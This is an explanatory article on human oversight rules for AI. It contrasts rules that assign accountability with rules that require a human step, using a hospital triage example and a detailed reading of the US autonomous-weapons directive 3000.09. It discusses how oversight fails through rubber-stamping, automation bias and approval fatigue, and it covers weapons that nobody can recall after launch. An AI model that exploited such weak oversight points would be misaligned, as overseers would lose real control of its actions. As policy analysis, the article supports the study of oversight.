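# Human oversight rules for AI: assigning responsibility to a person versus requiring a human step

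## Requiring a responsible person or requiring a human step

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise an AI system and have some power over its operation or effects. Rules on weapons, personal data, medical devices and high-risk AI all call for it. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), the researcher Ben Green has compiled more than forty policies that prescribe it for algorithms used in government decisions.

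Some human oversight rules take an accountability framing, making an identified person or body answerable for a system's use and results without specifying where in the process they must act. Others take a procedural control framing, requiring a human act, or a working power to act, at a stated point in the process. A procedural rule may require a human step, which is a review, approval or confirmation that must happen before a decision may take effect. Or it may require only a power to intervene, which is the ability to override, disregard or stop a system that would otherwise proceed on its own.

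Suppose a hospital uses software to score head scans for signs of bleeding, and radiologists read the scans with the highest scores first. One night the software gives a low score to a scan that shows a bleed, and the patient waits four hours.

If the hospital's rule makes a named doctor, such as the head of radiology, responsible for the results of the ranking, the software may order the queue at three in the morning with nobody watching. The head of radiology decides how to check the software. She may compare its scores with the final diagnoses every week, or she may do nothing at all. Whether she chose well comes into question after the patient has waited.

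If the rule instead requires a doctor to confirm each ranking, no scan can take its place in the queue until a doctor has acted. But a tired doctor who confirms forty rankings in two minutes has followed the rule, even though the scan with the bleed is still near the bottom of the queue with a confirmation logged beside it.

Five questions bring out the difference.

| | Accountability framing | Procedural control framing |
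|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | An identified person or body, such as the head of radiology or the hospital | Whoever stands at the stated point in the process, such as the doctor on duty, and often the organisation that must build that point in |
| What must they do? | Whatever enables them to answer for the results | Review, approve or confirm, or hold a working power to stop the system |
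| When? | At no fixed moment; the reckoning usually follows the outcome | Before the decision takes effect, or while the system runs |
| What proves compliance? | Records of who held the duty, what they decided and why | A log of confirmations, or a demonstration that the override works |
| What counts as a breach? | Nobody held the duty, or the person who held it cannot justify how they used the system | A decision took effect without the required act, or nobody could have stopped it |

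The rows on proof and breach matter most in practice. For accountability, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists audit trails, documented design choices, clear lines of ownership and mechanisms for investigating failures. A hospital could have all of these without any evidence that a doctor looked at a particular scan. A confirmation log shows that someone acted on that scan, but not whether they thought about it.

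The two approaches also differ in how breach relates to harm. A correct ranking that enters the queue unconfirmed violates the procedural rule even though it hurts nobody, but the missed bleed does not violate it, despite hurting a patient. Under the accountability framing, a breach usually depends on a judgment about someone's conduct, so it is slower to establish and harder to test for in advance. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes accountability on its own as reactive attribution, which oversight turns into a design objective. This slightly understates the value of accountability, because a head of radiology who expects to answer for missed bleeds has a reason to look for them beforehand, and people who favour the accountability framing rely on that incentive.

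### Responsibility, accountability, liability and control

Writers on AI governance often use responsibility, accountability, liability and control as near-synonyms, which causes much of the confusion about oversight rules. Responsibility here means having a task in one's charge. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify events to someone entitled to judge them. Liability is legal exposure to damages or a penalty. Control is the ability to change the outcome.

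Each can exist without the other three, and the hospital could easily contain all four cases:

- A junior doctor has the task of watching the rankings, but she cannot alter them, nobody ever asks for her findings, and the law puts any damages on the hospital. She has responsibility alone.
- The chair of the hospital board must explain the missed bleed to a public inquiry. He never had charge of the software, could not have changed the ranking and owes the patient nothing. He has accountability alone.
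- An insurer pays the patient's damages under its policy, having had no task to perform, no one to answer to about the ranking and no access to it. It has liability alone.
- An engineer whose old login still works could switch the software off. Nobody has given her that job, and nobody will question or sue her for leaving it running. She has control alone.

Critics worry about making people accountable or liable without giving them control. Crootof and her co-authors accept that a human may legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They use "liability sponge", a term from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, for a person who takes the blame for results she had no real ability to affect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a similar concern on technical grounds: arrangements that include a human can fail in ways that are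 often outside that human's control, and a law that ignores this invites scapegoating. Naming the head of radiology makes her accountable, and perhaps liable, without giving her a dashboard, a stop button or an hour a week to use them. Requiring a confirmation gives the doctor on duty a moment of control but does not settle who is accountable if she uses it badly.

### In, on and over the loop

Most discussion of procedural rules describes a person's role by its position relative to a loop. A human in the loop must act before each decision can take effect. A human on the loop monitors the system and may intervene, but its decisions can take effect without her. "Over the loop" is a less precise term. Serco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, a vendor's glossary entry, uses it for a person who defines the framework within which the system operates, and the Spanish government's data portal,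 datos.gob.es (2026), describes a similar role as "in command". In the hospital, the doctor who confirms each ranking is in the loop, a supervisor who watches the queue and can move a scan up is on it, and the committee that decides which scans the software may rank is over it.

"Human in the loop" has never had one fixed meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three separate traditions. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to provide responses that trained the model further. Crootof and her co-authors use the phrase more broadly than most, for anyone able to intervene in an individual decision, including people whom others would describe as "on the loop". They deliberately include people who intervene badly or never, because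 the law regularly puts such people in the loop.

They also show that whether a human is in the loop depends on which steps count as part of the task. An elevator has no human in the loop if the task is moving the car to the requested floor, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. Similarly, the scan software orders the queue by itself, but a radiologist eventually reads every scan. A hospital that describes the task as "diagnosis" can therefore truthfully report a human in the loop, even though no human is involved in the ranking that made the patient wait.

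Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the human's causal role instead of her position. A human is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but she can prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. The quickest way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If her role is constitutive, the scan never enters the queue, whereas if it is corrective, the scan enters wherever the software put it.

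Older scales of automation don't mark the difference between requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto. On the influential scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), higher levels give the machine more authority. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Although this is only one step on the scale, it means the computer no longer needs the human to do anything before it acts. If the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

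A mandatory sign-off is a gate under this taxonomy, even if it is routine. Someone who monitors outputs without having to sign them, and decides to leave one alone, is at a switch. Her inaction does not change that output, but Baum and Laux think it still serves a purpose because she would have corrected the output if it had been defective.

They divide corrective roles by time:

- In synchronous oversight the human can act before the individual decision takes effect, as the supervisor at the screen can. Elapsed time is not the criterion: if the hospital held all rankings for an hourly review before releasing them, that would still count.
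- In asynchronous oversight the human reviews logs afterwards and changes how the system behaves next time. A weekly audit may save future patients, but not the one whose scan waited four hours.
- In anticipatory oversight the human sets limits before the system acts, for instance a rule that any scan from a patient on blood thinners goes to the top. Baum and Laux separate this from ordinary design by three features: it happens while the system is in service, it concerns a particular deployment, and the human can revise the limits in the light of results.

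Anticipatory oversight covers much of what others mean by "over the loop", but is more precisely defined. Researchers have begun to adopt the scheme. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, uses it.

### In the loop and overseeing nothing

The taxonomy describes where a person stands in a causal chain, but not whether she does any good there. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A doctor who clicks "approve" on forty rankings in two minutes meets almost none of these conditions, yet she is in the loop on any definition because the queue would stop without her.

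Several things can keep the person in this role from providing a real check. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. For example, the doctor may have the scan open, with the bleed visible, and still confirm the low ranking because the software gave it. Repetition also causes what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people who must keep approving prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. The person may also lack the expertise or standing to disagree.

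Another difficulty is that a person whose action keeps the process moving is part of that process, and Baum and Laux argue that this reduces the critical distance she needs to check it. Her judgment itself may also come to depend on the system, which would make her check less independent and therefore less useful. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that she has absorbed its way of assessing risk and draws on it even when she overrides an alert.

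Baum and Laux therefore conclude that the role of oversight is always corrective rather than constitutive. This is a stipulation about the word, and a doctor who must confirm every ranking can plainly scrutinise every scan. They accept that one person may hold both roles at once, which they treat as a design problem. They suggest adding a second, structurally independent reviewer at a higher level, or having the software show where the doctor's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. However oversight is defined, requiring a human step guarantees an act but not scrutiny. Giving a supervisor the power to intervene doesn't guarantee scrutiny either, since the supervisor may never look at the screen.

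Organisations sometimes have reasons to leave the human's role undefined. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a part, it rewards anyone who says a system has a human in the loop without saying what that person does.

### What the human is there to do

Whether an oversight rule works depends on what its drafters wanted from the human, and they rarely say. Crootof and her co-authors identify nine roles for the human, and one person can fill several. Most of the argument over oversight rules concerns five of these roles.

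The most obvious reason to require a human step is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system named MIDAS that flagged people for benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not monitor and, when no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. This was not an experiment, so the gap cannot be attributed to the reviewers alone, and a review that leaves 44 percent of accusations false is a poor safeguard anyway. Correction can also mean removing a bias that the system has learned from its data, or adapting a sound general answer to an unusual person, as when a doctor knows that the patient refuses the blood transfusions on which a risk estimate relies.

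A human may also be there to bear responsibility, legitimately or as a liability sponge, or to justify decisions by giving reasons that the affected person can accept or contest. Crootof and her co-authors cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision.

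Protecting dignity is a separate purpose. In the strong version, a machine's decision about something important treats a person as an object, and a human decision-maker avoids this simply by being human. In the weak version, the human must also do something for the person, such as hear her side. Finally, a human can slow a process down, so a regulator worried about high-frequency trading could require human approval of each trade.

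The remaining roles are to take over when a system fails, preserve a job, link users to the system, and serve as a token that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and her co-authors suspect that many humans in the loop today are such tokens.

The roles need different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To justify decisions, she needs to understand how the machine reached them but doesn't need the power to alter them. A liability sponge, who is there to take the blame, need only be present. A rule can therefore serve one purpose and fail another. The hospital's confirmation rule supplies someone to blame and may reassure patients, but it corrects few errors if the doctors click through. It also slows the queue, which would be useful in stock trading but is a defect in a tool meant to get bleeding patients seen sooner. Some conflicts are hidden,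 because professionals who want to keep their jobs can present that aim as a concern for accuracy. A legislator who believes them may never ask whether a better algorithm would do more for patients.

### Rules that do both

Most real rules mix the two framings, including the US policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, and the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 concerns the ability to oversee high-risk systems and intervene in them. The Singapore government's announcement of its voluntary framework for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, mixes them in one sentence. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) promises to make humans accountable "by defining significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". The sentence presents procedural control as if it would produce accountability.

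IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers assigning responsibility and requiring human approval under separate headings. It asks organisations to allocate responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. It also advises them to audit the approvals, treating rare overrides and very short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. Neither sign is conclusive. For example, reviewers of an accurate system will seldom have anything to override.

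In one of its case studies, the two duties fall to different people. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the application and for ensuring appropriate human oversight, while specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. If a specialist approves a draft containing a false figure, the required human step has taken place, but the owner still has to answer for how the firm used the system.

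## US weapons policy: human judgment under DoD Directive 3000.09

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It binds the department, from the offices that design and buy weapons to the commanders who use them. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update, due by September 3. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

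The directive covers autonomy in weapons, whether or not it involves AI. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected AI to play a growing role in weapons but did not expect every autonomous weapon to use it. The policy applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, but excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not itself a weapon.

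### Duties on designers and duties on users

The policy section of DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), begins by requiring that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to "allow" commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force (paragraph 1.2.a). Because the weapon must only "allow" this judgment, it can meet the requirement even if nobody exercises it. The paragraph also doesn't specify when the judgment must happen, so it could be the second before firing or the evening before, when a commander approves the mission.

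The more concrete sub-paragraphs require testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and that it will complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The interface must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, report the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

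Paragraph 1.2.b requires anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of the weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's instructions on when it may fire. Someone can easily breach one paragraph without breaching the other. If a commander sends a well-designed anti-ship drone into a harbour full of ferries, the commander has breached 1.2.b, though the designers may have met 1.2.a. A weapon that its operators cannot work out how to switch off fails 1.2.a even if nobody ever uses it.

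Paragraph 1.2.f incorporates the department's five ethical principles for AI, which date from February 2020. Under the "Responsible" principle, personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI. This is the directive's plainest statement of responsibility, and it covers developers as well as users. But it places that responsibility on "DoD personnel" in general, so no specific person has to be responsible for a given weapon. The "Governable" principle is about control and calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

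### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on which of the directive's categories it falls into.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the V2U, a Russian munition that circles in search of a target and can reportedly find, choose and attack one with no link to an operator.

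An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by default, but its operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may perform other functions by itself, including tracking possible targets, suggesting them to the operator, timing the shot and homing in. Just Security also describes Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which drones that lost their radio signal could adjust their flight paths and detonate by themselves. The drones would be semi-autonomous under the US definitions because operators had picked the final target groups on their screens.

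In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon is a gate, because the weapon has no target until she selects one. The operator of a supervised weapon has a switch, because she can stop the weapon after activating it. Operators of other autonomous weapons may have neither role once the weapon is active. The directive treats supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so it also covers weapons that nobody can stop after activation.

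The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific target group. In the glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a general class of target or a particular model of tank does not. An operator who tells a drone to destroy "those six tanks" has therefore selected a target group, while one who tells it to destroy any tank of that model leaves the selection to the drone.

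The boundary also depends on intention, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do. Just Security discusses the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission while an operator only watches. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. The same aircraft could therefore change category when a commander changes the orders. To address this, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior approval unless they have obtained it. The rule is sensible, but it relies on commanders following it during a war, when an enemy may be jamming the link through which the operator gives consent.

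### Two approvals before a weapon reaches the field

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive during the Biden administration, gives an example that illustrates the approval process. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed "collaborative combat aircraft" that fly with a human pilot, who oversees any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that commanders could send to find and attack enemy bombers without a pilot's decision on each shot. Because "enemy bombers" is a class of target, these aircraft would be autonomous weapons. In addition to the checks that every US weapon goes through, they would need senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

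| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate judgment in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interfaces, doctrine and training allow them to do so, and to use it with appropriate care and lawfully |
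| Limits and bystanders | The design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, or ends them or seeks operator input; design and concept of use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance under those conditions and have shown that developers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
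| Failure and interference | The design addresses and minimises the likelihood and consequences of failure | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Operators | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it; the interface is understandable and has clear procedures for activation and deactivation |
| AI principles | Plans exist to keep any AI consistent with the department's principles | Deployment and use of any AI will be consistent with them |
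| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

At the earlier stage, the officials mostly look at a design and plans. For the bomber-hunting aircraft, they might ask whether a commander will be able to confine the hunt to one stretch of sea for two hours. Before fielding, they need evidence that commanders in realistic trials set such limits and understood what the aircraft would do within them. A working group supports the officials at both stages, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules.

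Both approvals apply to the aircraft rather than to a particular attack. Once the officials have cleared it for fielding, commanders can send it on any mission that approval covers. The aircraft needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved.

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

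- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers, provided that they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel targets only
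- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, for instance some kinds of electronic attack

Weapons exempt from the senior review still have to meet the design, testing and training requirements. The department's acquisition guidance must also require officials to document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon qualifies for an exemption. The directive does not require the military service to publish this documentation.

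The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the reviewing officials requests it (paragraph 4.2). The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on the waiver. The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. On a plain reading, the military departments would still have to carry out the testing required by section 3 and the legal review required by paragraph 2.9.c, but the three senior officials would no longer have to verify that either had happened.

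Little is publicly known about how demanding the process is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The department's most distinctive safeguard for autonomous weapons therefore went unused for more than six years. The department has since stayed "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). There may be good military reasons for this secrecy, but because of it outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon.

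### What changed in 2023

The 2023 revision kept the core duties. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the ethical principles, a flowchart and the working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Some smaller changes also affect human control. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select and engage targets after a communications failure unless an authorised person had already chosen those targets. The 2023 policy has no such rule. A weapon intended to select and engage new targets after losing communications would now count as autonomous and probably need senior review, so the protection has moved from the design of the weapon to the approval process. The 2012 policy also explicitly excluded legal review from the emergency waiver, while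 the 2023 policy relies on the separate duty in 2.9.c. Finally, the 2012 policy said testing would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, while the 2023 policy refers only to "sufficient confidence", which more accurately describes what testing can provide.

### Why "human in the loop" is missing

US policy does not require a human in the loop before a weapon can fire, according to Horowitz, who calls the belief that it does a myth. Many people hold that belief, including some senior defence leaders. The phrase appears nowhere in the directive, and he writes that his office left it out on purpose. People used it inconsistently, and in his view it falsely implies continuous human oversight of each weapon, which even ordinary weapons lack. For example, nobody supervises an unguided shell after it is fired. He also complains that the myth makes the armed services hesitate over autonomous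 weapons for fear of a rule that doesn't exist.

On his account, the policy requires an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who is accountable for it.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to defend ships against missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz finds human judgment both in the commander's decision to authorise the gun's use to protect the ship and in the operator's decision about when to switch to automatic mode. Both decisions come before the gun fires, though the operator's may come only seconds before. He does not hold one person responsible for the result, but paragraph 1.2.b places a duty of care on both. If the gun hit a friendly aircraft,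 investigators could ask the commander why she had allowed automatic fire in crowded airspace, and the operator why he had switched to it at that moment. The Phalanx doesn't need senior review because it is a defensive system of a kind that 1.2.d exempts.

Horowitz's next case is a future air-to-air missile with AI targeting, fired where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer vision algorithm and flies at whatever it identifies. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, so people exercise all of their judgment beforehand, and the person who authorised the force and the weapon is accountable. Horowitz compares this with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and maintains that the only difference is a smarter seeker.

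DoD Directive 3000.09 classes a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous only if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only targets the operator has selected. The missile can qualify if the pilot has picked out a particular enemy formation and the missile finds it again after launch. If she instead fires it into a patch of sky to attack any enemy aircraft it recognises, the missile selects the target and is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions. A human is accountable in both cases, but in the second she has judged that the missile will recognise enemies reliably, rather than that a particular aircraft is an enemy.

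With the uncrewed aircraft sent against bombers, a commander authorises the use of force and assigns the aircraft to the mission, and the aircraft launch missiles at bombers as they identify them. She judges the mission as a whole before it begins, possibly long before any shot. Horowitz says explicitly that she would be "accountable and responsible for the use of force". No operator needs to choose a target or even the moment to fire, so accountability falls largely on the commander, rather than on two people as with the Phalanx. She may be far away and know nothing of an individual engagement until it is over.

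Horowitz accepts that some cases are harder. An autonomous tank, for example, would meet a much wider variety of circumstances and targets, so he expects it to have a narrower mission and a large degree of human oversight. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to reconcile with accountability in a "cleaner" battlefield, such as open sky with few civilians. Nuclear weapons are an exception to his account because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a separate policy document, promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them.

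Defence officials still use the phrase. In June 2026 one told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong as a description of each engagement, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to engage targets without further operator intervention. It can be true if the task includes the decision to send the weapon. The same official added that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", which is much closer to what the directive provides.

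### How far the text supports the accountability reading

Horowitz reads US policy as securing human judgment mainly by making sure that someone answers for each use of force. The directive's text largely supports this reading for the moment when a weapon is used. No provision requires a human act before each engagement, and 1.2.b requires users to act with care and comply with the law. His reading is stricter than the text in one respect. He describes an informed human decision before the use of force as necessary, but 1.2.a only requires designers to make human judgment possible, and 1.2.b assumes that someone is authorising or operating the weapon.

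Much of the directive, though, controls procedure before the weapon reaches its user. The senior review is a human step in the strict sense, since a weapon that needs the three officials' approval may not proceed without it. The review applies to the type of weapon rather than to each shot, so people looking for a human in the tactical loop overlook it. The interface rules require developers to provide working controls. Under paragraph 2.9.b(7), the military departments must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment and to use the weapon with appropriate care. A service that fielded a weapon with uncertified operators would be in breach even if every shot struck a lawful target.

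The directive also requires a weapon that can't keep to its commander's intended limits to stop or obtain further input, which is hard to explain if the directive only assigns accountability. This requirement is close to Baum and Laux's anticipatory oversight, with the commander setting the bounds. It may also produce a human step in the middle of an engagement, if the developers choose to have the weapon ask its operator for instructions. They can instead design the weapon to end its own attack, and they would have to do so for a missile out of radio contact.

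The procedural duties also help make the accountability fair, because they supply some of the information that Crootof and her co-authors think a person needs before she can legitimately bear responsibility. The commander of the bomber-hunting aircraft has the power to decide whether they fly, where and for how long. To decide well, she needs to know things like how often their software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, and she depends on testing and training to find out. If the department skimped on both, she would be just as accountable formally, but for risks that nobody had measured, which would bring her closer to being a liability sponge in the sense described earlier.

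The directive doesn't make clear how a missile that nobody can recall, which is Horowitz's example, fits the principle that the department must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A strict reading of the principle would rule out the missile, while the definition of an autonomous weapon seems to permit it. One could argue that the department satisfies the principle by withdrawing that model of missile from service after a bad result, or that a missile able to abort its own attack is enough. Horowitz doesn't discuss how to reconcile the missile with the principle.

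The directive lists people who must exercise care but provides no way to divide blame among them when something goes wrong. It sets no penalties and creates no procedure for investigating an unintended engagement, leaving such matters to the law of war and other rules, as is normal for a policy on acquiring and using weapons. The claim that "a human is always accountable" therefore depends on the wider military system, and nobody could verify it from the directive alone.

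### What counts as appropriate

The most common complaint about the directive is that it doesn't define its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary has no entry for the phrase, though it defines terms as basic as "operator" (a person who operates a platform or weapon system). Just Security reports that no formal or agreed definition exists elsewhere. The danger is that a developer could present almost any arrangement as appropriate, including one in which a commander approves a mission and hears nothing more until the weapons have finished.

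The US government says the vagueness is deliberate. Just Security summarises a 2016 statement by the US Mission to the United Nations, which explained that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. This argument has some merit. A ship facing a salvo of missiles may have no time for a person to approve each shot, and requiring approval could get the crew killed. A drone watching a house in a town may have hours, and there are people in the street. A fixed level of human involvement low enough for the ship would be reckless in the town.

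The appropriate level of human judgment may differ between weapons, but that doesn't explain why the department hasn't set out how to decide it. Just Security lists the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail as relevant factors. The directive could have required reviewers to record their conclusion on each. Instead, three senior officials decide what counts as "appropriate" in a review the public doesn't see, and for exempt weapons the decision is left to the ordinary acquisition process. The lack of a definition would matter less if the department published its decisions, because past decisions can clarify a vague standard, as court rulings do for words like "reasonable".

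The terms that the directive does define also leave hard cases. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The drones seem semi-autonomous because the commander has selected a specific target group. But by the time they arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the machine, rather than the commander, judges which vehicles were part of the group she selected. If the swarm then attacks something unlawfully, it is uncertain whether she can be held responsible, because the formation she approved as a target had already scattered.

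This case is awkward for the accountability reading in particular, because Horowitz's examples all end with a commander who answers for the use of force, and they assume that what happened is what she authorised. The directive's requirement to stop or seek input if an engagement departs from the commander's intentions would help only if she had stated them precisely enough for a drone to detect the departure, as in "Destroy the formation, and return if it disperses." Most of the human judgment in such an operation would then lie in writing the order.

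### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

Section 3(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days. It also required a review every year afterwards. According to Horowitz, the department previously had to review its directives every ten years.

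NSPM-11 does not say whether the update should keep, drop or define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which has two aims that can conflict. Agencies are to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and they are to ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Applying this definition strictly to every weapon would strengthen the power to intervene and make it harder to justify a missile that nobody can recall. The emphasis on speed makes such a reading unlikely. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties, censorship and unlawful surveillance, not the choice of targets.

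In a letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops (Gallego 2026). He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an accident, hoping that a host country would then restrict American bases or overflights. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, he feared shorter testing, weaker safeguards and less ability for commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force. These changes would mostly affect procedural parts of the directive, and a revision could make all of them while leaving the chain of command formally responsible for every attack.

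Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that won't attack their own forces. That interest protects civilians less directly, and it may weaken when a service is rushing to match an enemy's drones.

Some critics want the update to cover more than weapons. NOTUS reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems to help identify targets in the war with Iran, and that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Such software can fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system.

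The proposal addresses a weakness in the existing categories. If software produces a list of targets and an officer approves each one before a guided missile is launched, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because a human selected its target, so it needs no senior review. Yet if the officer has only a few seconds per target and no independent information, most of the judgment comes from software that senior officials had no duty to examine. The bomber-hunting aircraft, where nobody approves individual shots, would get far more scrutiny.

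Congress may act before the department publishes anything. Horowitz favours legislation that makes a human decision central to the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the duty to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to NOTUS, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

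## Attempts to require human control of weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires only that a weapon allow human judgment. Campaigners, diplomats, senators and at least one AI company have sought stricter written requirements, usually for some form of human control over the weapon itself.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in a 2013 briefing on UK policy. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Article 36 wanted human control over each attack, so a commander's approval of a whole mission might not be enough.

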